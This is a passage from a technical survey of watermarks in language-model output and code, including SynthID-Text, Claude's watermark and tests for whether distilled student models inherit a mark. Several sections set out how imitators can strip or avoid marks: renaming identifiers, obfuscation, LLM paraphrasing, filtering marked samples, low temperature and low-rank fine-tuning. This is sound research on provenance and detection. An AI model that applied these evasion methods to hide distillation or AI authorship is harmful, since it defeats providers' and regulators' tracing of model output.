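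4. A program tests the resulting code and calculates a p-value. If the code fails or the mark is too weak, the model gets feedback and tries again.

About 52% to 62% of names in human-written code start with a marked letter. To check a program, the company counts the names that start with a marked letter and uses a one-sided binomial test. If the usual rate is 55% and 18 of 20 names start with a marked letter, the p-value is about 0.0009. Short programs give much weaker evidence. With only eight names, the p-value can't fall below 0.008, even if all eight start with a marked letter. For 30 names or more, Fahad and colleagues switch to the normal approximation, although a computer could do the exact calculation just as easily.

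They tried the method with two commercial models on two collections of short programming problems, MBPP and HumanEval. At a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 1% of unmarked programs, they detected 96.7% of marked programs from Gemini 2.5 Flash on MBPP and 90% on HumanEval. For Claude Sonnet 4, they detected 87% on MBPP and 64% on HumanEval. Detection was lower on HumanEval, whose solutions contain fewer names and comments.

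Between 89% and 97% of the marked programs passed their tests. Only the marked programs got a second chance after an error, so their pass rate on MBPP can't be fairly compared with the roughly 64% for unmarked programs. The detector counts a program as marked only if it passes its tests, so anyone who checks a suspect program needs a set of tests for it.

Fahad and colleagues examined code from the marked models themselves, not from students trained on it. So did *ACW* (2024), which uses equivalent forms to recognise AI-generated code. A student might well learn a preference for certain first letters, since the pattern is simple and appears in almost every program. But a company testing for it would need a better estimate of the normal rate. Claude's unmarked programs tended to use the marked letters less than the comparison programs did, so a rate taken from human code doesn't suit every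 model.

### What formatting and renaming remove

An imitator can rewrite marked code before training on it. Chen and colleagues ran 100 marked samples from each of three methods through several tools. The table below gives the results, and its DuCodeMark column is for the version that changes the naming style.

| Tool | CoProtector: marks removed | CodeMark: marks removed | DuCodeMark: marks removed |
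|---|---|---|---|
| Clang-format (formatter) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tigress and ProGuard (obfuscators) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CodeLlama (language model) | 96% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-4o (language model) | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The formatter had no effect because it changes only the layout, while these marks are in the names, expressions and printed text. The obfuscators, which make code hard for people to understand, removed every mark. Chen and colleagues argue that this still protects the owner, because a model learns less from code whose names have lost their meaning. That is true of obfuscators, but an imitator can also change names without losing their meaning. For example, changing `totalCount` back to `total_count` in all its C code would keep every word of the name but remove DuCodeMark's trigger.

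Rewriting programs with language models seemed less practical. Only about 5% of the programs that CodeLlama rewrote still compiled (passed the basic check required before a program can run), compared with 62% to 66% for GPT-4o, which took about nine seconds per sample. These figures are a poor guide to what an imitator could do in late 2026. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones would break far fewer programs. An imitator could also process many samples at once and discard those that failed.

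PromptMark became much less reliable when Fahad and colleagues asked a newer model, GPT-Codex-5.3, to paraphrase programs and give the variables other natural names. The chance that a marked program scores higher than an unmarked one fell from 0.98 to 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Removing comments instead lowered it only to 0.95, so most of the mark was in the names.

Watermarks embedded through the choice of each token are subject to the same attacks. *Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (2024) reports that renaming variables and adding code that never runs can erase these watermarks, and that they are more fragile in code than in prose. A newer design, in *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (2026), reportedly withstands several changes that don't affect how a program behaves.

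If an imitator can find the marked samples, it may be able to discard them instead of rewriting any code. *DeCoMa* (2025) describes a dataset-cleaning tool that reduces code to general patterns and looks for pairs of patterns that occur together suspiciously often. In tests by Chen and colleagues on code-completion data, it found every CoProtector sample and 97% to 98% of CodeMark's. It found only about half of DuCodeMark's samples, and the remaining mark was still easy to detect. But largely the same researchers developed DeCoMa and DuCodeMark, and they designed DuCodeMark to avoid the single fixed pairs that the tool looks for. A tool that counted naming styles instead might find more of DuCodeMark's samples.

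## Marks placed in the choice of each token, from 2023

A synonym rule applies only to words the provider has listed in advance. The 200 translated sentences that He and colleagues tested contained about 30 such words. From 2023, researchers published methods that add the watermark while the model generates the text.

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 entries or more. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, the model might give "grey" a probability of 60% and "overcast" 40%. A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. A provider can mark the text by changing the probabilities or by replacing the source of randomness. Either way, a secret key determines which tokens to favour, and these change from one place in the text to the next.

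### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, change the probabilities. Their method works as follows:

1. The model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token.
2. A program hashes the previous token together with the key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a share γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
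4. The program adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token.
5. It converts the logits into probabilities and draws the next token.

Adding δ to a logit multiplies the token's weight in the draw by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. If "grey" is green and "overcast" is red, their weights are 0.6 × 7.4 ≈ 4.4 and 0.4, so the probability of "grey" rises from 60% to 92%. If the colours are the other way round, the probability of "grey" falls to 17%.

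In the simplest version, the program never picks a red token. That can ruin a sentence, because "Obama" may be on the red list after "Barack". With the softer rule, a red token with a probability of 99% drops only to about 93%.

To test a text, the provider needs only the key and the text itself. It recreates the lists and counts the green tokens, g, among all T tokens. Under the null hypothesis, each token has a chance γ of being green, which gives:

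z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a text of 200 tokens contains 128 green ones, where chance would produce about 100. Then z = 28/√50 = 3.96. The normal curve gives a one-sided p-value of 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, and the exact binomial calculation gives 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 22,000. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, so they would not flag this one, but they would if it had one more green token.

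They tested the method on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, which continued about 500 news articles by 200 tokens each. With δ = 2 and half the vocabulary green, the continuations contained an average of 159.5 green tokens, and the test flagged 98.4% of them. With δ = 1, it flagged only 77%. The passages it missed were mostly ones where the model had little choice of tokens, such as a sports report that it had apparently memorised.

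### What changed from synonym lists

A provider using a green list doesn't need a dictionary of synonyms. The model already assigns higher probabilities to tokens that fit the sentence, so nobody has to check whether "outstanding" can replace "great" in "a great deal". Almost any choice between plausible tokens can carry part of the mark, including how to open a sentence, which connecting word to use and how to phrase an idea, so a few hundred tokens can be enough for a test.

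The provider also knows in advance what share of green tokens to expect from a model that wasn't trained on its output. Such a model may use "great" more often than "outstanding", but "great" is green after some words and red after others, so the effect mostly cancels out. Repeated phrases and unlucky keys can still leave enough of an imbalance to cause false positives.

The number of previous tokens in the hash is a compromise. If the hash uses only one, an outsider could collect many answers and work out the lists by counting what follows each common word. If it uses five, a single edit changes the lists for the next five tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest two or three for the basic method. As with CATER's contexts, using more tokens also gives a student more separate preferences to learn.

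### A wave in the probabilities

Kirchenbauer and colleagues wanted to recognise machine-written text. In the same year, Zhao and colleagues designed a mark called GINSEW to identify student models trained on a provider's output. The synonym rules had the same purpose, but with GINSEW the provider embeds the mark by changing token probabilities.

The provider divides the vocabulary at random into two equal groups, which stay the same for every answer. A secret function turns the second token of each query into a number, h, between 0 and 1. If Q is the total probability of the first group at some step, the provider changes it to:

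Q′ = (Q + ε(1 + cos(f × h))) / (1 + 2ε)

Here f is a secret frequency and ε sets the strength of the mark. The second group gets the remaining probability. With ε = 0.2, the setting in the main experiments, a group whose probability starts at 50% ends up between 36% and 64%, depending on the query. If the provider plots the group's probability against h for many queries, the points follow a wave.

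To test a suspect model, the provider sends it many queries and looks for a wave of frequency f in its answers. The score is the strength of the signal near f divided by its average strength at other frequencies. In one example, a student scored above 20 and an unrelated model close to 0. Zhao and colleagues suggest a threshold of 5.

GINSEW scored 100 on all three tasks in the ranking test where CATER scored between 76 and 83. After the random synonym swaps, it still scored between 87 and 93. Students with fewer layers learned the wave less well. For two-layer students, the scores were 64 and 54 on the two tasks tested, not far above the 44 that a random order would give.

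These tests used the suspect model's token probabilities, which Zhao and colleagues assume an arbitrator could inspect. A provider with black-box access has only the text, so it must record each token as a one if it belongs to the first group and a zero if not, then look for the wave in that sequence. The researchers tried this on one translation student and got a score of 8.35, which is above the threshold, but a single student is little evidence of how often the method would work.

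GINSEW can also produce a bad token where only one token makes sense, a problem the soft green list largely avoids. Suppose the only sensible next token has a probability of 99% and belongs to the first group. At the bottom of the wave, the formula lowers that group's probability to 0.99/1.4, or 71%, so a random draw would produce a token from the other group 29% of the time. Zhao and colleagues mostly used beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence instead of drawing each token at random. This probably kept out most of the bad tokens, and their translation students scored 34.2 BLEU against 34.6 for the unmarked model. The problem would be worse in a chatbot that draws its tokens at random.

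### Keyed sampling

Scott Aaronson proposed a different approach in 2022, while working at OpenAI. It leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but replaces the random numbers used to pick each token with numbers the provider can recreate from a key. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, Aaronson developed the method with Hendrik Kirchner.

The program uses the key and the preceding few tokens to compute a number, r, between 0 and 1 for every possible next token. It then calculates r^(1/p) for each token, where p is the probability the model gives that token, and picks the token with the highest result. Suppose "grey" has p = 0.6 and r = 0.5, while "overcast" has p = 0.4 and r = 0.7. The results are 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.31 and 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.41, so the program writes "overcast". After other words, the values of r would be different and the program might pick "grey".

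Averaged over all possible keys, this rule picks each token with exactly its probability under the model, p. For a random r, −ln(r)/p behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p, and the token with the highest r^(1/p) is the one with the shortest wait. If "grey" has a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4, "grey" comes first 60% of the time.

The chosen tokens still tend to have high values of r, and a tester with the key can check this by adding up −ln(1 − r) over the tokens. Each token adds 1 on average in unmarked text, and 1.5 in marked text where the model had two equally likely options. After 64 such choices, the expected total is 96 in marked text and 64 in unmarked text. The standard deviation for unmarked text is 8, so the gap is four standard deviations. A green list with δ = 2 needs about 110 such choices for the same gap, even though it changes the probabilities.

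Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this kind of mark to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The game is as unpredictable to the players as it would be with dice, but someone who knows about the digits can tell from the record of moves that they were used.

One drawback is that a customer who asks the same question several times may get less varied answers, because the same key and preceding tokens always give the same numbers.

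### The SynthID-Text tournament

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed for its Gemini chatbot. Instead of picking the token with one formula, the program runs a knockout tournament. With three rounds, it works like this:

1. A hash of the key and the last four tokens gives every token in the vocabulary three random-looking bits, each 0 or 1.
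2. The program draws eight candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities. The same token can appear more than once.
3. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher first bit goes through, and a random choice settles any tie.
4. The four winners compete on the second bit and the last two on the third. The final winner becomes the next token.

Dathathri and colleagues usually ran 30 rounds. That would require 2³⁰ candidates, more than a billion, but a program can calculate the effect of each round directly. If a token has probability p and bit b, and all the tokens whose bit is 1 have a total probability of G, the token's probability after the round is:

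p′ = p × (1 + b − G)

If the bit is 1 for "grey" and 0 for "overcast", G is 0.6 and the probability of "grey" becomes 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84. If the bits are reversed, that probability becomes 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The table compares one round of the tournament with a green list that uses δ = 2.

| How the key treats the two words | Share of keys | "Grey" with a green list | "Grey" after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
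| Favours "grey" | 25% | 92% | 84% |
| Favours "overcast" | 25% | 17% | 36% |
| Treats them alike | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Average over keys | 100% | 57% | 60% |

The green list moves the average towards an even split, so the less likely word appears slightly too often. The tournament leaves the average at 60%. It preserves the average for any set of probabilities because b and G both average 0.5 over random keys, which makes the factor in brackets in the formula average 1.

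To test a text, the provider averages all the bits of all its tokens. With 200 tokens and 30 rounds, there are 6,000 bits, and in unmarked text about half should be ones. If the bits are independent, an average of 0.526 would be four standard deviations above the expected 0.5. But 30 rounds provide less than 30 times the evidence of one round, because once the first round has raised the probability of "grey" to 84%, the later rounds have less influence on the choice.

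In tests on three open models, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than keyed sampling, especially when the models had less choice. It also preserved more variety between answers. Watermarking with thirty rounds slowed one of the models by only 0.57%.

The average of 60% holds over many keys, but a provider normally uses only one. With a fixed key, the same four tokens always lead to the same preference, which could make a text repeat in a loop. The program therefore switches the mark off when those four tokens have already appeared in the same answer. This keeps the probability of any single answer unchanged on average, but several answers to the same question can still be more alike than they would be without the mark.

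A provider can also let more than two candidates compete in each match. This strengthens the mark but changes the average probabilities and makes the text somewhat worse.

Keyed sampling and the tournament need a random draw. If a customer sets the model's temperature to zero, the model always picks the most probable token, and neither method can leave a mark. A green list still works because it changes the probabilities before the model picks a token.

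### Why code is harder to mark

All these methods need several plausible options for the next token, so they are weaker on code, which has low entropy. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example `for (i=0; i<n; i++) sum+=array[i]`, in which the first few tokens largely determine the rest, whether a person or a model writes it.

The following table shows how quickly the evidence disappears when half the vocabulary is on the green list, δ = 2, and every token in the text involves the same kind of choice.

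| Choice at each token | Expected share of green tokens | Tokens needed for an average z of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of equally likely tokens | 88% | 28 |
| Two equally likely tokens | 69% | 110 |
| One token at 99%, another at 1% | 51.7% | about 13,800 |
| Only one possible token | 50% | never reached |

Real text mixes these cases. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure the mixture with what they call spike entropy, which for these settings is S = Σ p/(1 + 0.76p), summed over all possible next tokens. It ranges from 0.57 for a token with no alternative to almost 1 for a completely open choice. They prove that a text of T tokens should contain at least 0.88 × T × S green ones, where S is the average over the text. Their news continuations had an average S of 0.807, so the bound was about 142 green tokens in 200. The observed average was 159.5.

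A green list can also damage code. Suppose a program has 100 tokens, and at each one the model gives the only correct token a probability of 99.9%. The chance that all 100 are correct is about 90%. If the green list splits the wrong tokens evenly between green and red, a δ of 2 lowers that chance to about 79%, because half of the correct tokens are red. The tournament would leave the chance at 90% on average if no four-token context recurs, but its mark would be no easier to detect in such code than the green list's.

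Lee and colleagues address both problems with SWEET, a version of the green-list method that skips every token whose entropy is below a threshold, both when the model generates code and when someone tests the code for the mark. The correct symbols keep their original probabilities and no longer dilute the count of green tokens. Lee and colleagues report that SWEET preserved code quality much better than earlier marks and was easier to detect.

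Suppose 80% of a program's tokens have no alternative and the other 20% are choices between two equally likely tokens. If a tester counts every token, the expected share of green tokens is only 53.8%, and reaching an average z of 4 takes about 2,760 tokens. Counting only the choices reduces the requirement to 110 choices, which would appear in about 550 tokens of code.

To find the places where the model had a real choice of token, the tester has to estimate the entropy at each place, which means running a language model on the code. An ordinary green-list test needs only the key. A simpler filter could skip keywords, brackets and operators by using the programming language's grammar instead of a model, but it would sometimes skip a real choice, such as whether to write a `for` or a `while` loop.

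Low entropy is also a growing problem for prose. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to predict the next token with more certainty, and that training a model on human preferences can further reduce the variety of its output. The best models may therefore be the hardest to mark, although imitators have the most reason to copy them.

### The watermark in Claude

In August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* that Anthropic's new models would mark the text they generate. Two days later, Anthropic said the mark is a version of SynthID-Text. Google had been using the original SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024 or earlier.

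Anthropic marks its models' text to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Article 50, as quoted by CREATe, a copyright research centre, requires providers to make their models' output "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Anthropic signed the accompanying code of practice in July 2026, along with several other large AI companies. It marks text worldwide because, it says, it does not yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region.

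Anthropic's mark covers the places where an imitator would collect answers, although the company doesn't present it as a defence against imitation. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the paid programming interface, the Claude Code programming tool and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. By November 2026, supported models ranged from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Fable 5.2. Text from Sonnet 4.6 may not reliably carry the mark if a customer changes the temperature or related settings.

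The mark contains no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation. If Anthropic found it in a suspect model's answers, the mark would point to Claude as the source of the training data but would not identify the account that collected it. How much a mark built for transparency could prove about ownership is a separate legal and statistical question.

Anthropic acknowledges that the mark is weak in several kinds of text:

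- Short passages contain too few choices. According to UNU, the United Nations University, the code of practice excludes texts of fewer than 200 tokens.
- Factual passages often have one right answer. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica".
- Proofread text consists mostly of the customer's own words, so only Claude's corrections can carry the mark.
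- Code often has to be exact. The mark can still appear where the choice is arbitrary, for example in comments.

If Claude's version works like the published tournament, nobody has to label in advance the passages that must be exact. After "2 + 2 =", almost every candidate drawn is "4", so "4" wins whatever its bits are.

The limit on short texts matters less when testing a suspect model, because the provider can ask it thousands of questions and combine the answers. The limit on code is more serious, because a student model trained mainly on programs would be trained on far fewer marked choices per token of training data than one trained on essays.

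### The dispute over quality

Anthropic says that the watermark has no practical impact on the quality of Claude's answers and that readers can't tell marked text from unmarked text. It reports that its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but gives no figures. For published evidence, it relies on two experiments by Dathathri and colleagues.

In the larger experiment, Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a marked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Across about 20 million answers, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%. Both differences favoured the marked model, but neither was statistically significant. In the other, people compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side. They showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

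The technology writer John Gruber rejects this evidence in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). He argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing and that a writing tool should always choose the best word. A reader who gets "mango and bananas" where "mango and pineapple" would have been better won't press the thumbs-down button, so the harm won't show up in the ratings. He also argues that the mark must make the text worse by definition, since it sometimes raises the probability of a worse word. 404 Media reports similar criticism from the journalism academic Jeff Jarvis.

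Mowshowitz replies that the model's output was already random. If Claude always wrote its most probable word, any mark would have to replace some of those words with less probable ones. But a model that gives "overcast" a probability of 40% writes it 40% of the time without a watermark, and the tournament doesn't change that figure on average.

This answers Gruber's argument from definition. The argument is largely right about the green and red lists Gruber describes. In the weather example, the green list raised the probability of the less likely word from 40% to 43%. SynthID-Text in its standard form has no such bias. Its mark sometimes favours the worse word, as Gruber says, but it favours the better one often enough to compensate. A writer who always wants the most probable word is objecting to random sampling, which sometimes picks less probable words even without a watermark.

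Gruber's criticism of the thumbs-up ratings is stronger. Few people rate an answer because of one adjective, and collecting 20 million answers doesn't help if raters ignore the difference. The side-by-side comparison is more relevant, but it used Gemma 7B, a small open model, to answer general questions, so it didn't test careful prose from a leading model. The mathematical guarantee also allows answers to vary less from one another, which would matter to someone who asks for ten versions of a headline. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing a blind comparison in which professional editors judge marked and unmarked Claude text.

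### Who can test for Claude's mark

In August, Anthropic promised a detection service "soon". According to Anthropic's support page, the service is now in private preview for regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups. Companies that have to check the marks on their own Claude output can also apply. The general public can't use it yet, as Stellman (2026) pointed out on 20 November in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

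Anthropic holds the key, so it can test a suspect model without this service. A developer it accused could check the result only with access to the detector or to an independent tester who has it.

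## Whether a student model inherits the mark

A mark in the teacher's answers can show that a student was trained on them only if the student reproduces it. The synonym marks of 2021 passed easily to students because each rule was the same in every context. Token-level marks such as Claude's favour different tokens depending on the preceding words, and the student doesn't have the key that determines which ones. It can still learn the bias if the same contexts appear often enough in its training data.

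### Learning without the key

Fine-tuning teaches the student to predict the teacher's next token. Its error at each token is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that the teacher actually wrote. Suppose a green list has raised the teacher's probability of writing "grey" after "cold and" from 60% to 92%, which leaves 8% for "overcast". If q now stands for the student's probability of "grey", its average error there is:

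−0.92 × ln q − 0.08 × ln(1 − q)

The error is 0.54 at the unmarked probability, q = 0.6, and reaches its minimum of 0.28 at q = 0.92, so training pushes the student towards the marked probabilities. The student can get there by learning what usually follows each context, without learning the rule.

The same thing happens with keyed sampling and SynthID-Text, because all the student's examples come from a single key.

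When the hash covers the last two tokens, learning which tokens are green after "cold and" doesn't help the student predict which are green after "wet and", as with the hashed phrases of 2011. If the hash covers only the last token, the same tokens are green after every "and", so the training data has many examples of each pattern. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 contexts of one token, 2.5 billion of two and 125 trillion of three. A training set of 14 million tokens contains an average of 280 examples for each one-token context, but only one example for every 180 two-token contexts. In real text, some contexts are far more common than others. Pairs such as "of the" recur thousands of times and supply much of what a student can learn about a two-token mark.

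### Short contexts and long ones

Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, measured this effect with Llama 2 7B, an open model, as both teacher and student. The teacher wrote 640,000 marked passages of 256 tokens, about 164 million tokens, and the student trained on each passage once. The student then wrote 200-token continuations of 5,000 news articles without a watermarking program. The researchers tested each continuation separately for the mark and reported the median p-value, which would be about 0.5 for an unmarked model.

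*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* describes a similar comparison with a Llama 1 student trained only on marked continuations of Wikipedia articles. Here the researchers pooled 30,000 of the student's tokens into each test, so the p-values are much smaller.

| Tokens in the hash | Green list, one 200-token text | Keyed sampling, one 200-token text | Green list, 30,000 tokens | Keyed sampling, 30,000 tokens |
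|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | – | – | – |
| 1 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | – | 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 3 | – | 0.006 | – | – |
| 4 | – | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The teacher's text was about equally easy to detect at every context length from one token up, so the decline comes from how the students learn. A weaker bias also transfers less well. When Gu and colleagues lowered the bias δ from 2 to 1 with a one-token context, the student's median p-value rose from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.02.

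Short contexts have drawbacks for the provider. With no context, the green list never changes, so an imitator could find it by counting words. Short contexts also make keyed sampling repetitive. With two tokens in the hash, 34% of the three-token sequences in the teacher's answers were repeats, compared with 3% for the unmarked model, and the student learned the repetition along with the mark. With four tokens, the teacher's figure fell to 9%, but the student hardly learned the mark.

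Longer contexts slow the learning but don't stop it. Gu and colleagues trained another student to match the teacher's probabilities with a green list set by the previous two tokens. When they trained it on more data for five times as long, its median p-value fell from 0.1 to 0.012. They saw no sign that the improvement was levelling off.

Even a median p-value of 0.1 is useful to a provider that can ask for more text. Ten passages with p-values of 0.1 and no contexts in common would have a combined p-value of around 3 × 10⁻⁵. The provider therefore needs a test for the mark in a model as a whole, across a very large number of tokens.

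### The radioactivity test

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* set out a statistical test for whether a model was trained on watermarked text. A watermark is radioactive if training on marked text leaves enough of the mark in the model for such a test to detect. The term comes from image research by Sablayrolles and colleagues, who in 2020 altered pictures so that any classifier trained on them would carry a detectable trace.

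In the main experiment, the teacher was Llama-2-chat 7B. Its watermark used the previous two tokens to select a quarter of the vocabulary as the green list, and added a strong bias (δ = 3) toward those tokens. The teacher wrote 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. The student was Llama 1 7B, an older model trained on different data. The researchers varied the marked share of its fine-tuning set from 0 to 100% and filled the rest with unmarked text from the same teacher.

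If the provider has the suspect's weights, it can run the test without asking the suspect to write anything:

1. The provider takes marked text from its own model, either old answers or new ones.
2. It feeds this text through the suspect and, at each position, records the token that the suspect considers most likely to come next.
3. It uses the key and the preceding tokens of the marked text to check whether the predicted token is green.
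4. It discards predictions that the suspect could have copied, as well as duplicates.
5. It counts the remaining green predictions and calculates a binomial p-value.

This works better than examining the suspect's ordinary output because marked text contains many of the contexts in which the mark would have appeared in a student's training data. It can also detect a tiny bias. With the 225,000 predictions in this experiment, a green share of 25.4% instead of 25% is enough for a p-value of 10⁻⁵.

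Step 4 prevents the serious error of treating repetition within a passage as evidence of training. Suppose a marked passage contains "the old harbour", and "harbour" is green after "the old". If "the old" comes up again later in the passage, almost any competent model will predict "harbour" because the phrase appeared earlier. This would count as a hit even for a model never trained on marked text. The provider therefore skips any position whose context has already appeared in the passage, and counts each combination of context and predicted token only once across all passages.

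The researchers checked these rules on models that had seen no marked text, so the average p-value should have been 0.5. Each test used a million tokens. When they removed only duplicate combinations, the average was 0.053 with access to the weights and below 10⁻³⁰ when the suspect answered marked prompts, because the answers reused phrases from the prompts. With the full rules, the averages were 0.46 and 0.42, respectively.

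With black-box access, the provider sends prompts from its own marked text and scores the answers, skipping any context that appeared in the prompt. A filter also limits scoring to contexts common in the teacher's marked output. In one comparison, the filter lowered the p-value from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹² after 75,000 tokens.

The table shows how little marked text was enough in each situation.

| What the provider can use | It kept the answers the student trained on | It has only other marked text |
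|---|---|---|
| The suspect's weights | p < 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked | p < 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked |
| The suspect's answers | p < 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked | p < 10⁻⁵ with about 10% marked |

A provider that suspects a commercial rival is usually in the bottom right corner. In that case, the test scored 600,000 of about 1.5 million tokens collected from the suspect. Collecting 1.5 million tokens takes about 15,000 queries at 100 tokens an answer.

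The strength of the trace depended heavily on how the student was trained. In tests of 10,000 predictions on students whose data was all marked, the p-value was 10⁻²¹ after one pass over the data and 10⁻³⁵ after four. A version of LoRA, which saves memory by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, left a much weaker trace than full training (10⁻¹¹ against 10⁻³²). The trace was almost equally strong in students with 7 billion and 13 billion weights.

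The provider also has to test text similar to the marked text the student was trained on. For a student trained on marked English, the test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English, but between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² in four other languages, which share few contexts with English.

### Students of marked reasoning

Imitators now often want a model's worked reasoning more than its short answers. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested whether marks pass to students through worked solutions to maths problems. TextSeal is a form of keyed sampling that uses a second key for a random 10% of tokens, so that the same question can lead to different answers.

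The teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, attempted 5,000 problems with each of three marks, all using three-token contexts, and once without a mark. The researchers kept only solutions that were complete, correct and free of long repetitions, and dropped problems that the student, Qwen2.5-3B, could already solve. They then fine-tuned the student with LoRA and tested it on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems.

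| Mark on the solutions | Solutions kept | Student's GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 64.5% |
| None | 2,400 | 75.5% |
| Keyed sampling | 1,991 | 78.8% |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | 79.9% |
| SynthID-Text | 2,408 | 75.2% |

The marked solutions were as useful for training as the unmarked ones. The differences between the marks probably mean little, since the unmarked student's score rose to 78.8% when the researchers trained it on only 1,991 solutions.

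The students inherited all three marks. For TextSeal, the p-value was 2.1 × 10⁻⁸⁴, or 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ when the test gave more weight to places where the teacher had a real choice of token. To prevent false positives, Sander and colleagues applied the same rules against copying and duplicates. They also checked TextSeal's formula on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages, and the error rates matched it down to about 10⁻⁴. That check covered the detection of marked text, not of students. No experiment could confirm a probability of 10⁻¹¹⁰, so the figure is best read as very strong evidence of a bias rather than as a literal error rate.

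The conditions were also as favourable as possible, because the researchers had the student's weights and fed it the same solutions it had trained on (the top left corner of the earlier table). A provider could repeat this only if a rival had published its model, and if the provider had kept the solutions and knew which ones the model had trained on.

### Watermark basins

In October 2026, Chang and colleagues, from largely the same team at Meta, published a test that needs only the suspect's answers. Counting tokens produces evidence only where the suspect repeats an exact context from the marked text. But answers written under one key differ from other answers in thousands of small ways, and the new test adds these up:

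1. The provider chooses a subject, such as maths, and has its model answer 512 questions under the real key and under each of 999 decoy keys.
2. It takes a small unmarked model as a probe. For each answer, it calculates the gradient, which is the list of small changes to the probe's weights that would make the answer more probable.
3. It averages the gradients for each key, and does the same for the suspect's answers to other questions on the subject.
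4. It removes the 100 directions in which the answers of 43 ordinary models vary most, since these reflect the task and general style.
5. It measures the angle between the suspect's average and each key's average, and gets a p-value from the real key's rank among the decoys.

The "basin" in the paper's title refers to an experiment in which the researchers changed a student's weights directly. A small change in the direction that distinguished the student from an unmarked one removed the mark, but the mark was still detectable after much larger changes in the direction of ordinary maths training. The researchers mapped only one student and one key in this way.

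In the much larger main trial, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned 24 models, with 135 million to 8.2 billion weights, on 1,900 solutions marked with TextSeal. They trained up to 50 students of each model for each context length, and compared the new test with the black-box token count from 2024.

| Tokens in the hash | New test, 1% threshold | Token count, 1% threshold | New test, 0.1% threshold | Token count, 0.1% threshold |
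|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 52% | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 78% | 29% | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 65% | 7% | 45% | 1% |

Longer contexts still weaken the evidence, but far less than they weaken the token count. The test also worked with other marks. For SynthID-Text with three-token contexts, it detected 96% of Qwen2.5-3B students at the 1% threshold, while the token count detected 8%.

Chang and colleagues conclude that the test mostly misses students that failed to learn the task, so an imitator can escape detection only by giving up the ability it wanted. Most of their results fit this conclusion, but an exception is the students based on Qwen3-8B-Base, which solved 87% of the GSM8K problems. With three-token contexts, the test caught only 24% of these students at the 0.1% threshold.

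The evidence on false positives is better than in most earlier work on marks in student models. The test flagged none of 50 students trained on unmarked solutions from the same teacher, so it responds to the key and not merely to the teacher's style. However, the error rate varies from key to key. At a 5% threshold, the typical key flagged 4.3% of unmarked models, but the worst of the 1,000 keys flagged 26%.

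The suspect answered 1,900 questions in the main trial. In a separate check with contexts of one or two tokens, the test identified every student model from about 600,000 tokens of output, or roughly 110 long answers. The provider has most of the work, because it must generate over half a million answers under the different keys. This took about 450 hours on one graphics processor with a 14-billion-weight teacher, and a leading commercial model would need far more. The provider can reuse the results for every suspect.

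Three conditions made a large difference at the 1% threshold with three-token contexts:

- When 10% or less of the 1,900 solutions carried the mark, the test did no better than chance. It caught over 90% of students once the share reached 75%.
- With a LoRA rank of 512, which allows large changes to the model, the test caught every student. At rank 16, it caught 16%.
- When the imitator collected answers at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1, detection fell from 99% to 51%.

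### A mark in the scores

An imitator can also use a provider's model as a judge. The student generates all the answers itself, the judge returns only a score for each, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The judge provides no text that could carry a mark, so *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) hides one in the scores.

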